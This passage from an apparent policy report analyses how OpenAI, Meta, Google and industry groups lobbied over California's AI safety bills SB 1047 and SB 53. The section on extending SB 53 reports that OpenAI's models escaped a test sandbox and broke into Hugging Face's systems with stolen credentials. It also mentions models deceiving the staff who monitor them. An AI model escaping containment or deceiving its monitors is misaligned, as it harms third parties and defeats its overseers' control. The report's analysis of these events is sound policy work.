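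Kwon's other main argument was that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while a single national framework would help the United States compete with China and set standards abroad. He also argued that decisions about how openly to release models involved export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. He feared that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who warned that companies might "simply not release models in California".

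Kwon proposed a narrower role for the states. They could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help build data centres and power plants. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, whose main regulator is the federal government.

The argument about weapons is strong against SB 1047's standard of care, because a court would need specialist knowledge, some of it probably secret, to decide whether a company took reasonable care against biological misuse. But a state needs little such knowledge to make a company publish its safety plan or to protect an employee who reports a danger. Kwon did not distinguish between these duties. SB 53 later dropped the standard of care and kept the disclosure and whistleblower rules, so it should have troubled OpenAI much less.

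The federal alternative was also limited. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and to three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one backed the AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one funded education. None of these aims involves requiring developers to write safety plans or report incidents. President Trump revoked the executive order five months later.

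### Wiener and two former employees reply

Wiener answered the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a release from his office, saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and doubted that it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving Californians without that law's protection.

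His remark about the provisions is nearly right. Kwon did cite three parts of the bill (the SSPs, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models) as examples of a state taking on national security work. He was objecting to who would hold the powers. He did not criticize what the bill required of developers, and he did not discuss the audits, the shutdown duty or the size of the penalties.

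Wiener went too far, however, when he inferred that OpenAI appeared to accept the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had endorsed only the intent behind some of them, and because OpenAI thought California should not regulate this area, it had no need to explain how the state should do so.

But this kind of objection left Wiener with nothing to negotiate. He could accept or refuse each of Anthropic's requests, and he accepted several, but he could have satisfied OpenAI only by giving up the regulation of frontier models. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion, so OpenAI had had a chance to ask for smaller changes.

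On national security, Wiener cited support for the bill from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Their support weakens Kwon's suggestion that security concerns count against a state law, though neither man spoke for a federal agency.

*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) also reported that Wiener called the threat that companies would leave a "tired argument". The bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office. This answers only half of Lofgren's warning, because a company could still have withheld a model from Californians, though it would then have lost one of the largest markets in the world.

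The next day two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. William Saunders had worked on the company's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they called OpenAI's complaints "not constructive" and doubted its good faith.

They answered Kwon point by point. The federal proposals he cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress passed a serious law, it could override California's. SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already voluntarily committed to at the White House and the Seoul summit. OpenAI had also threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act, but had stayed.

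They also described what they considered broken promises at OpenAI. The company had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. They wrote that it had also released GPT-4 in India without following its own safety procedures, and had claimed to have strict security despite a major breach.

These episodes are good evidence against relying on voluntary commitments, but they do not settle which government should replace them with law. Saunders and Kokotajlo's better answer to Kwon is that Congress could override a state law later, so California did not have to wait. They did not address his worry about splitting scarce expertise. Their charge of bad faith is also harder to establish than that of inconsistency, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to regulate AI, and a person can sincerely want a federal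 law and oppose a state one. That position becomes less convincing the longer Congress does nothing. Two years later, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### The letter on SB 53

OpenAI took a different approach to SB 53. On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom instead of Wiener and did not mention the bill by name. By then Wiener had expanded SB 53 into a transparency law, and it was before the Assembly. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed a safe harbour, a rule that treats a company as complying with one law because it meets another standard. The proposal worked as follows:

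1. A frontier developer enters into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, or signs a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice.
2. California then considers that developer compliant with the state's own requirements.
3. Smaller developers do not need either route, because California exempts them from rules that large companies are better able to bear.

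The federal agency Lehane meant was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for capabilities that matter to national security, under voluntary agreements with companies. AI companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they will meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. On a plain reading, it would have complied with California's law from the first day without doing anything new.

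Either route would have been enough, but the two involve very different obligations. The table compares these with SB 53's main duties at the time, including the audits that the Assembly's privacy committee had added in July.

| SB 53 in August 2025 | The EU code | A CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety protocols and risk assessments | Send them to the EU's AI Office; publish summaries only where necessary to deal with systemic risks | Tests whose results need not be public |
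| Report critical safety incidents to California's Attorney General | Report serious incidents to European authorities | No report to California |
| Independent annual audits from 2030 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Testing by the agency, mainly for national security |
| Penalties sought by the Attorney General | Fines under the AI Act, sought by the EU | No penalties |

Lehane did not name any California duty that would still apply under his proposal. If the legislature had adopted his wording, a company with a CAISI agreement could have kept its safety plan private and told the state nothing about incidents. The whistleblower rules might not have applied to that company either, depending on whether they counted as "state requirements".

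His case for the proposal had some merit. Companies should not have to write two sets of documents for the same purpose, and the code did overlap with SB 53. CAISI could run tests that California could not, including tests that need sensitive information. A safe harbour would also have given companies a reason to accept federal testing, which no federal law required, because developers that refused would have faced the state's rules. The next day, OpenAI (2025) described the letter as a way to avoid a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills, which it said could slow innovation without improving safety.

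The main objection is that California would have given up enforceable duties in exchange for a company's signature on a voluntary agreement or code. A company can leave a voluntary agreement with CAISI, and the agency has no power to fine it or stop a release if the tests go badly. The European code is firmer, because a company that leaves it must still obey the AI Act in Europe. But signing the code does not prove that a company follows it, and only European authorities could act if it did not. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, from the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, distinguishes harmonisation, which cuts duplicate paperwork and leaves each government able to enforce its own rules, from substitution, in which one set of rules cancels the other. Lehane called his proposal harmonisation, but by these definitions it was substitution.

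In a better version, California could have accepted a document written for EU or federal regulators if it contained the same information, required the company to keep meeting the other standard, and restored the state's duties if the company stopped doing so. The final text of SB 53 does something similar, but only for incident reports. For those, a developer has to meet the federal standards, not merely sign an agreement.

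Two of Lehane's other warnings did not apply to SB 53. He asked Newsom to protect start-ups, but the privacy committee had already limited the bill to larger developers. He also warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental review before building projects go ahead and has made housing much harder to build. SB 53 did not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model.

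In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, the interviewer called the idea that only federal standards should apply "a funny thing to say to a state governor". Wiener rejected the idea, saying he had little faith in Washington to pass meaningful safety rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quoted an OpenAI employee who was "concerned about the vibes" of the company's public statements, and a critic who suspected that its real aim was to reduce the number of bills.

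### The Encode subpoenas

In the same month, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and was one of three sponsors of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A sponsor in California is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. Encode had also filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, in his attempt to block its conversion into a for-profit company. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI.

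Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the dispute public on X in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had also received subpoenas.

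Kwon replied publicly that the subpoena was a routine step in litigation. He argued that Encode had chosen Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who paid for Encode's work and whether it was cooperating with a competitor. Process servers often work as deputies too, and this one had telephoned Calvin beforehand. Kwon denied that the subpoena was related to opposition to SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

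OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about funding, since Encode had entered the case voluntarily. The demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the bill dealt with safety disclosures and Musk's lawsuit with OpenAI's corporate structure. Kwon linked the two because he suspected that one rival might be funding both efforts, but he offered no evidence that Musk had paid Encode. Whatever OpenAI intended, Encode, a small organisation, had to deal with a large company's lawyers in the last weeks of the legislative session, over a bill the company wanted to change. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that he might be risking his career by doing so.

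### After the signature

When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, which it called the most effective approach to AI safety. OpenAI was praising the feature closest to Lehane's proposal, but the law's federal route covers only incident reports, so the company got little of what he had asked for.

OpenAI was still sympathetic to stopping state laws altogether. In a 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in Forlini's (2026) Fortune article *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Lehane described a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws as a sign of how seriously Congress took the issue. He supported the goal of a strong national approach and promised to "take direction from Congress" on how to reach it. He did not endorse the moratorium, but Forlini thought the post strongly suggested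 that OpenAI favoured it.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its latest model release, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Responding to earlier complaints from OpenAI and similar companies, Wiener told Broadband Breakfast that opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something" (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

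OpenAI then backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, two laws modelled on California's. Both have stronger requirements than SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Illinois, for example, requires the independent audits that California dropped.

Lehane (2026) explained the strategy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July. He called it "reverse federalism": states pass laws that mirror one another, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts it. Under the state laws, he wrote, developers should have a safety framework, publish their risk assessments, report serious incidents, and undergo independent audits. Calvin questioned the name, writing "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me" in a post that The Next Web quoted.

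The content of the strategy was new for OpenAI. In August 2025 Lehane had proposed a rule that would have excused his company from California's disclosures, incident reports and planned audits. Eleven months later he called all three essential. But he kept the rest of Kwon's argument, writing that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. He also warned of "policy creep" if states added too much to the common core.

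The distinction between audits and technical reviews probably explains OpenAI's position in Massachusetts. Lehane later wrote that the company supported independent audits in the bill there, although it had disagreed with Anthropic about the proposal for regular outside evaluations. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while an evaluator has to judge how dangerous the model is. OpenAI wanted evaluations done under federal rules.

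### The request to extend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team used a LinkedIn post to ask California to go beyond the common core. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident because the law's reporting duty excludes safety evaluations of this kind, as KQED explained in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

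OpenAI called SB 53 an important foundation. It asked that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, and that cybersecurity be strengthened throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it meant conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information". The hack of Hugging Face meets both conditions, since the models broke into another company's systems with stolen credentials and reached its production database. The definition would exclude many other worrying events, such as a model escaping its test environment and moving through its developer's own network, deceiving the staff who monitor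 it, or shutting down another organisation's servers without reading anything confidential. OpenAI's second request would help prevent some of these events, but its first would not require developers to monitor for them.

Monitoring also differs from reporting, since a developer could watch its models closely, find that one had broken into a hospital's records, and tell neither the hospital nor the state. The passages that Engadget and The Next Web quoted do not ask for a duty to tell anyone. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) filled much of this gap in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that companies should promptly notify affected parties in writing when a model under development gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. He added that OpenAI had advocated this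 in California.

Lehane's wording is broader than the August wording because it covers damage as well as loss of confidentiality. It is also narrower, because it applies only once a model has gained access, while the August wording also covered conduct that could lead to access. The notice would go to the victim. Lehane also wanted federal requirements for reporting other serious incidents to the government, and OpenAI was still working out what these should cover.

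Calvin nonetheless welcomed OpenAI's request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers, and it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. Anthropic had asked for improvements when it endorsed the bill, but not for rules on monitoring models during training.

OpenAI had its own reasons to make the request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it could show regulators and investors that the company took the hack seriously. One expert he interviewed thought that costly new duties might also hold back smaller rivals. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. The new duty would also have resembled what OpenAI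 was starting to do anyway. By September, according to Lehane, the company had expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI described the new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays", but the company had already taken on that burden.

The hack explains OpenAI's request for a stronger state law better than it explains the company's whole change of position. OpenAI was already interested in a common state standard before the breach became public. Lehane published his defence of state laws on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI had by then backed laws outside California. In August, it also became willing to ask one state to move ahead of the others.

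### Whether California adopted the changes

The legislature did not adopt OpenAI's amendments in 2026. The session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, and California's constitution generally requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. That left legislators about a week to write the changes and find a bill to put them in. The Next Web reported at the time that it was unclear whether OpenAI could succeed, and that neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson had responded to Politico's questions.

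The best evidence, which comes from after the session, suggests that the legislature did not amend SB 53. On 9 September Mission Local still described the law as failing to cover the summer's incidents. A spokesperson for Newsom told the site that the law "was designed to be updated" but did not mention any update awaiting the governor's signature. On the same day Lehane listed the California bills that OpenAI was supporting. None of them amended SB 53, though he would have had good reason to mention an amendment his company had requested. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session updated in October, also lists no such amendment, but it covers only selected bills.

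The next regular session begins on 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, so any amendment that the new legislature passes will probably go to his successor.

### Four more endorsements

Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four other California bills on 9 September. Two were the auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 requires makers of synthetic DNA, or of the equipment to produce it, to follow federal screening standards, which makes it harder to obtain the material for a biological weapon.

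All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the announcement could not have changed their text or won them votes. Newsom signed the two auditing bills that day and SB 1119 the next. OpenAI (2026) had already written to him in support of SB 1119 on 28 August, so only three of the endorsements were new.

The bills also differ in how much they require of OpenAI. AB 1864 and the two auditing laws mainly regulate other organisations. Lehane repeated that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments, but accepted that California could help set the rules in the meantime. This was a concession, because OpenAI had warned in 2024 against dividing scarce expertise between governments and had objected in July to states carrying out technical reviews.

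SB 1119 imposes the most on OpenAI itself. It requires safeguards including age checks or default protections for children, parental controls and independent audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the law also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue the operator. The law is popularly called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly coached him.

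OpenAI helped shape this bill before supporting it. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, worked with the three legislators who wrote it, and Forlini's sources said the talks were intense at times. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic had done something similar with SB 1047, asking for specific changes and then judging the result. Kwon's letter had made that kind of bargaining impossible in 2024.

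Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past. He wrote that the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He offered no such explanation for SB 53.

### The claim to have supported SB 53

In the same article, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws. That is true of 2026, when the company praised the law and asked the state to extend it, but it poorly describes the company's position in 2025, when support could have helped the bill pass.

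The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. While the legislature was considering the bill, Lehane wrote a letter asking for a safe harbour that would have freed OpenAI from most or all of its duties under the bill. Calvin, who had worked for the bill and received a subpoena about it, called the claim that OpenAI had supported it "a little funny".

But some accounts of OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 are also too simple. The Assembly committee's final analysis did not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents, and Kwon had denied that the company opposed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, which is fair if it means that the company tried to weaken the bill's effect. Engadget dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, before the bill existed, evidently confusing it with SB 1047.

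Kwon's description of the letter as mere comments on harmonisation understates what Lehane asked for. Lehane's proposal would have let a developer replace its duties under SB 53 with an agreement that California had no power to enforce. Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047 in 2024 without opposing it, but its requests would have left developers with duties that the state could enforce. OpenAI supported SB 53 after it became law, having earlier tried to make its own compliance largely optional.

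## Google, Meta and xAI: letters, trade associations and Elon Musk's endorsement

Meta and Google came out against SB 1047 in the early summer of 2024, well before OpenAI did. Both wrote to legislators in their own names and belonged to trade associations that campaigned against the bill until Newsom vetoed it. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. The companies put up less open resistance to SB 53. Meta gave it qualified approval, and trade associations made the most detailed objections.

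### Meta's letter to Wiener

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter about SB 1047. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, this was Meta's first public attack on state-level AI regulation. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but he objected that the bill would hold companies to standards nobody had written yet and would ask too much of developers who release open-source models. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Newsday, that the bill would make AI less safe and fragment regulation.

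The complaint about standards was about the tests a developer had to name in its safety plan before training began. Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for such tests and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use. House Science Committee Democrats agreed in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, calling the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped".

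This was a fair description of the science in 2024, and Anthropic had a similar worry. Wiener replied in a San Francisco Chronicle article, which GovTech republished as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, that he was only requiring large companies to do "the safety testing that they have publicly committed to doing". AI developers had signed a pledge at the White House the year before.

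His reply counters the idea that testing was impossible, since a company that promises to test its models presumably thinks the tests reveal something. It is weaker against Sherman's actual complaint, because the early bill required companies to assure the state that their tests were good enough, which is harder than promising to run them. The August change to reasonable care eased this problem, because a court could apply that standard without an official benchmark.

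### Why the burden was heavier for open-weight models

Meta's other complaint came from how it distributes its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control, and customers use them over the internet. If a customer misuses a model, the company can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Meta publishes Llama's parameters, so it can't do any of this to a copy someone has already downloaded. Users can also train the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Meta may never find out.

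SB 1047 required developers of both closed and open-weight models to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm, including harm from modified copies. Closed developers could keep improving their safeguards after release, but open-weight developers had to get them right beforehand, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or else keep the model private. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Meta argued that developers would keep their models private for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with them.

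Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee supported the bill but conceded part of this argument in June 2024. The bill held the original developer responsible for a copy of its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. But much less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Staff cited OpenAI's guidance that changes start to appear after 50 to 100 examples, which they estimated at about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

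Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety over such a wide range of modifications, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." The figures show when behaviour begins to change, not necessarily when a safe model becomes dangerous, but they make Meta's concern look reasonable. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027, which would have left open-weight developers with the original threshold for at least the law's first two years.

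A heavier burden on open-weight models can still be fair. Their developers cannot recall them, which makes the duty harder to meet but also makes a mistake more dangerous. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, a sponsor of the bill, told the Chronicle that a company imposing a severe risk on the public without good justification "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences". Meta chose to give up control of its models and had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to do so.

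Both sides compared AI models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, said that a carmaker is responsible if its seat belts fail. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would hold carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Banafa's comparison would fit if an unmodified copy of Llama explained how to make a pathogen, since the defect would be Meta's. Midha's would be closer if a terrorist had added weapons data that Meta had never used.

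The hardest case is probably in between, when a user removes a model's refusals and obtains dangerous knowledge that the model already had. The user would have removed the protection from knowledge that Meta supplied. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court could have asked whether Meta had tested for this before release and what it had found. Those seem sensible questions, since Meta knows that users can remove its safeguards.

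### Wiener's reply on open source

Wiener answered Sherman's letter the day Meta sent it. "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing," he said, according to the Washington Examiner. He thanked Meta for its feedback but warned that some people in the technology industry opposed any AI regulation, however narrow.

Both of his statements about the bill were essentially true. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Newsday reported that no existing model had reached that cost by July. But Meta's argument concerned start-ups as users of AI, not as developers. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many start-ups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. If Meta stopped publishing its best models, these companies would lose a free product even though the bill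 required nothing of them.

It is hard to judge how likely this was. Meta had an obvious interest in predicting it, but people outside the company had similar worries. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. The AI Alliance, an industry group, said that the bill would chill open-source development and make companies more dependent on proprietary systems, but its opposition is weaker evidence of a wider concern because IBM and Meta had launched the group.

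Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped devise. Chinese developers did take the lead in open-weight models, but only after Newsom had vetoed the bill, so their lead is not evidence that the bill would have caused it.

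Wiener had already changed the bill to define when a developer would stop being responsible for a model that someone else had modified. A week before the August amendments, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but that this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the amendments when they appeared.

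McKinley's remark puts Meta somewhere between Anthropic and OpenAI. Sherman had criticised the bill's requirements, which Wiener could amend, whereas OpenAI later objected mainly to California doing the regulating. But McKinley's remark suggested that Meta did not expect amendments to resolve its objections. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also still opposed the bill after the August amendments. He said they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. He had a point about open source, since the final text still made the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned cheaply.

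### Meta's response to SB 53

According to press accounts, Meta considered SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation but saw room for improvement. This was friendlier than anything Meta had said about SB 1047, but it was not an endorsement, and Meta was not among the supporters on the Assembly committee's final list.

SB 53 removed most of what Sherman had objected to in SB 1047. He had said that no standards existed for the tests, and the new bill let each large developer choose its own tests and decide which results would be cause for concern. He had also objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, and SB 53 required them only to describe how they assessed and limited catastrophic risks. The requirement to describe how they prevented theft of model parameters applied only to unreleased ones. Meta could therefore support SB 53 and still oppose SB 1047.

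SB 53 affects open-weight releases because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. A developer that publishes the parameters of a new frontier model must therefore publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Meta would have to publish those findings by the time it gave up control of the model.

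*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* suggests that SB 53 was more popular than SB 1047 partly because it was less severe, replacing liability with self-reporting. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, made the same point more critically.

Not every account presents Meta as friendly to SB 53. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report, described the signing as the end of a "lobbying battle" with large technology companies, and named OpenAI and Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta tried to stop the bill, because the phrase may refer to the whole two-year dispute, and a company can lobby for changes and then praise the result, as Anthropic partly did with SB 1047.

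### Google's opposition

Google opposed SB 1047 too, but less is publicly known about its reasons. In its letter to legislators, Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Newsday reported that Google and Meta thought the state should regulate people who exploit AI to cause harm, not developers.

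Google's remark about jurisdictions, like the warning from Lofgren that OpenAI later quoted, is more plausible for deployment than for development, since a company could not have escaped the bill by moving. Google does not name a provision it wanted changed in that remark, and the press reports that quote the company mention no proposed amendments. This makes its position harder to test than Anthropic's, which came with a list of requests.

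SB 1047 dealt only with disasters, and the argument for regulating users instead of developers is weaker there than for ordinary harms such as fraud, where the state can often catch the offender and compensate the victim. California already punishes murder and sabotage, with or without AI, and the people most likely to attempt a mass-casualty attack are among the least likely to be deterred by another penalty. Developers are easier to find and can test a model before anyone misuses it.

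The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent long letters about SB 1047 but said little in them about its whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on those provisions. Current and former Google employees had joined OpenAI staff that June in calling for stronger protections. The companies may have said little because they accepted this part of the bill, or because attacking it would have looked bad.

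After the veto, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider told The Verge that the company joined "many small and larger developers in thanking Governor Newsom". Her statement confirms that Google still wanted the bill to fail after the August amendments.

Google's view of SB 53 cannot be inferred from its view of SB 1047. The committee's final list does not include Google as a supporter or an opponent. Google DeepMind's existing safety framework suggests that Google could have complied fairly easily, but a company may object to a law requiring something it already does voluntarily.

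### The trade associations against SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest campaign against SB 1047. In March 2024 it wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee for itself and seven other groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In the letter, published by CCIA (2024), the groups argued that the federal government should set the rules and that responsibility should rest with people who misuse a model. They also warned that the bill would discourage open-source releases. Companies later made these arguments too.

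The coalition also pointed out what it called a catch-22 in the early text. A developer had to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before starting to train it, but could find this out only by training and testing it. Assembly committee staff quoted the complaint and agreed that the timing was confusing. They removed the exemption that depended on this finding, which was probably not the solution the coalition had hoped for, because every developer of a covered model would then have to write a safety plan and assess the model's risks.

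In another good argument, the groups wrote that judging risk by a model's size made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto six months later. He may not have taken it from the coalition, since academics and other critics said similar things, but of the industry's arguments, it was the closest to his own.

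Other claims in the March letter were weaker. The coalition wrote that incident reporting was incompatible with open source because developers would have to monitor every use of their models. But the bill did not require Meta to report an attack it had no reason to know about.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged the Assembly to vote no after the August amendments, accepted that they had touched on perjury and the timing of training. It maintained that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of clarification could repair it. Several of its specific claims do not match the amended text:

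- It compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine. The bill required reasonable care, which is not a guarantee.
- It described developers as liable for any potential harm from a model built on theirs. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had violated the bill, and the main penalties also required actual harm or an imminent threat.
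- It warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A cyberattack counted only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, far beyond ordinary phishing.

The Chamber had a stronger case against the checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic had also asked legislators to drop. It added that customers might move to foreign providers to protect their privacy. That seems possible, but it would depend on how many customers the checks affected, and few bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

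In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom, on behalf of the coalition, to veto the bill. The groups agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but repeated that there had been "no fixing this bill". If no amendment could have made it acceptable to them, Wiener had little reason to offer more concessions.

### Incumbents and theoretical harms

The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed the bill from the start. In a letter of 11 March, it praised the planned public computing cluster but argued that the rest of the bill would protect the largest companies from competition (Chamber of Progress, 2024). The early text exempted "derivative models", those built on an existing model, from most of its duties, while a start-up that trained a new model from scratch would have to meet them all. The association expected this to reduce the number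 of new models and entrench existing ones.

This was a reasonable criticism of the March text, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well. As training became more efficient, smaller companies might have been covered too. Legislators then dropped the performance test and limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million. In June the Assembly committee also made the original developer responsible for derivatives of its model, which removed much of the advantage the association had complained about. In its analysis of those changes, the committee still quoted the association making the same argument.

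The argument is also odd coming from the Chamber of Progress, which represented Google, Meta and Amazon, according to The Verge. If the bill had protected these companies from competition, they would have had a commercial reason to support it. They may have thought that the cost of complying outweighed this benefit, or that the association was wrong about who would gain.

In August, NetChoice, another technology association, joined the Chamber of Progress and six other groups in asking Newsom to veto the bill. The groups accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated model development instead of misuse (NetChoice, 2024). They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and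 so pose no existential threat.

The lack of a past catastrophe was a weak reason to reject a bill about models that did not yet exist. The research was also weak support for rejecting it, because a model can give a terrorist useful instructions without learning anything independently, and this kind of misuse was one of the bill's main concerns. Newsom's working group later reported growing evidence of this danger.

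The bill based its $100 million threshold on the average market price of cloud computing. The groups also pointed out that large customers negotiate private contracts and discounts, so nobody knows the true average. This could have caused disputes about models near the threshold. The bill reduced the problem by relying on the developer's own reasonable estimate, and a company planning to spend several times the threshold would have known it was covered.

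### The associations on SB 53

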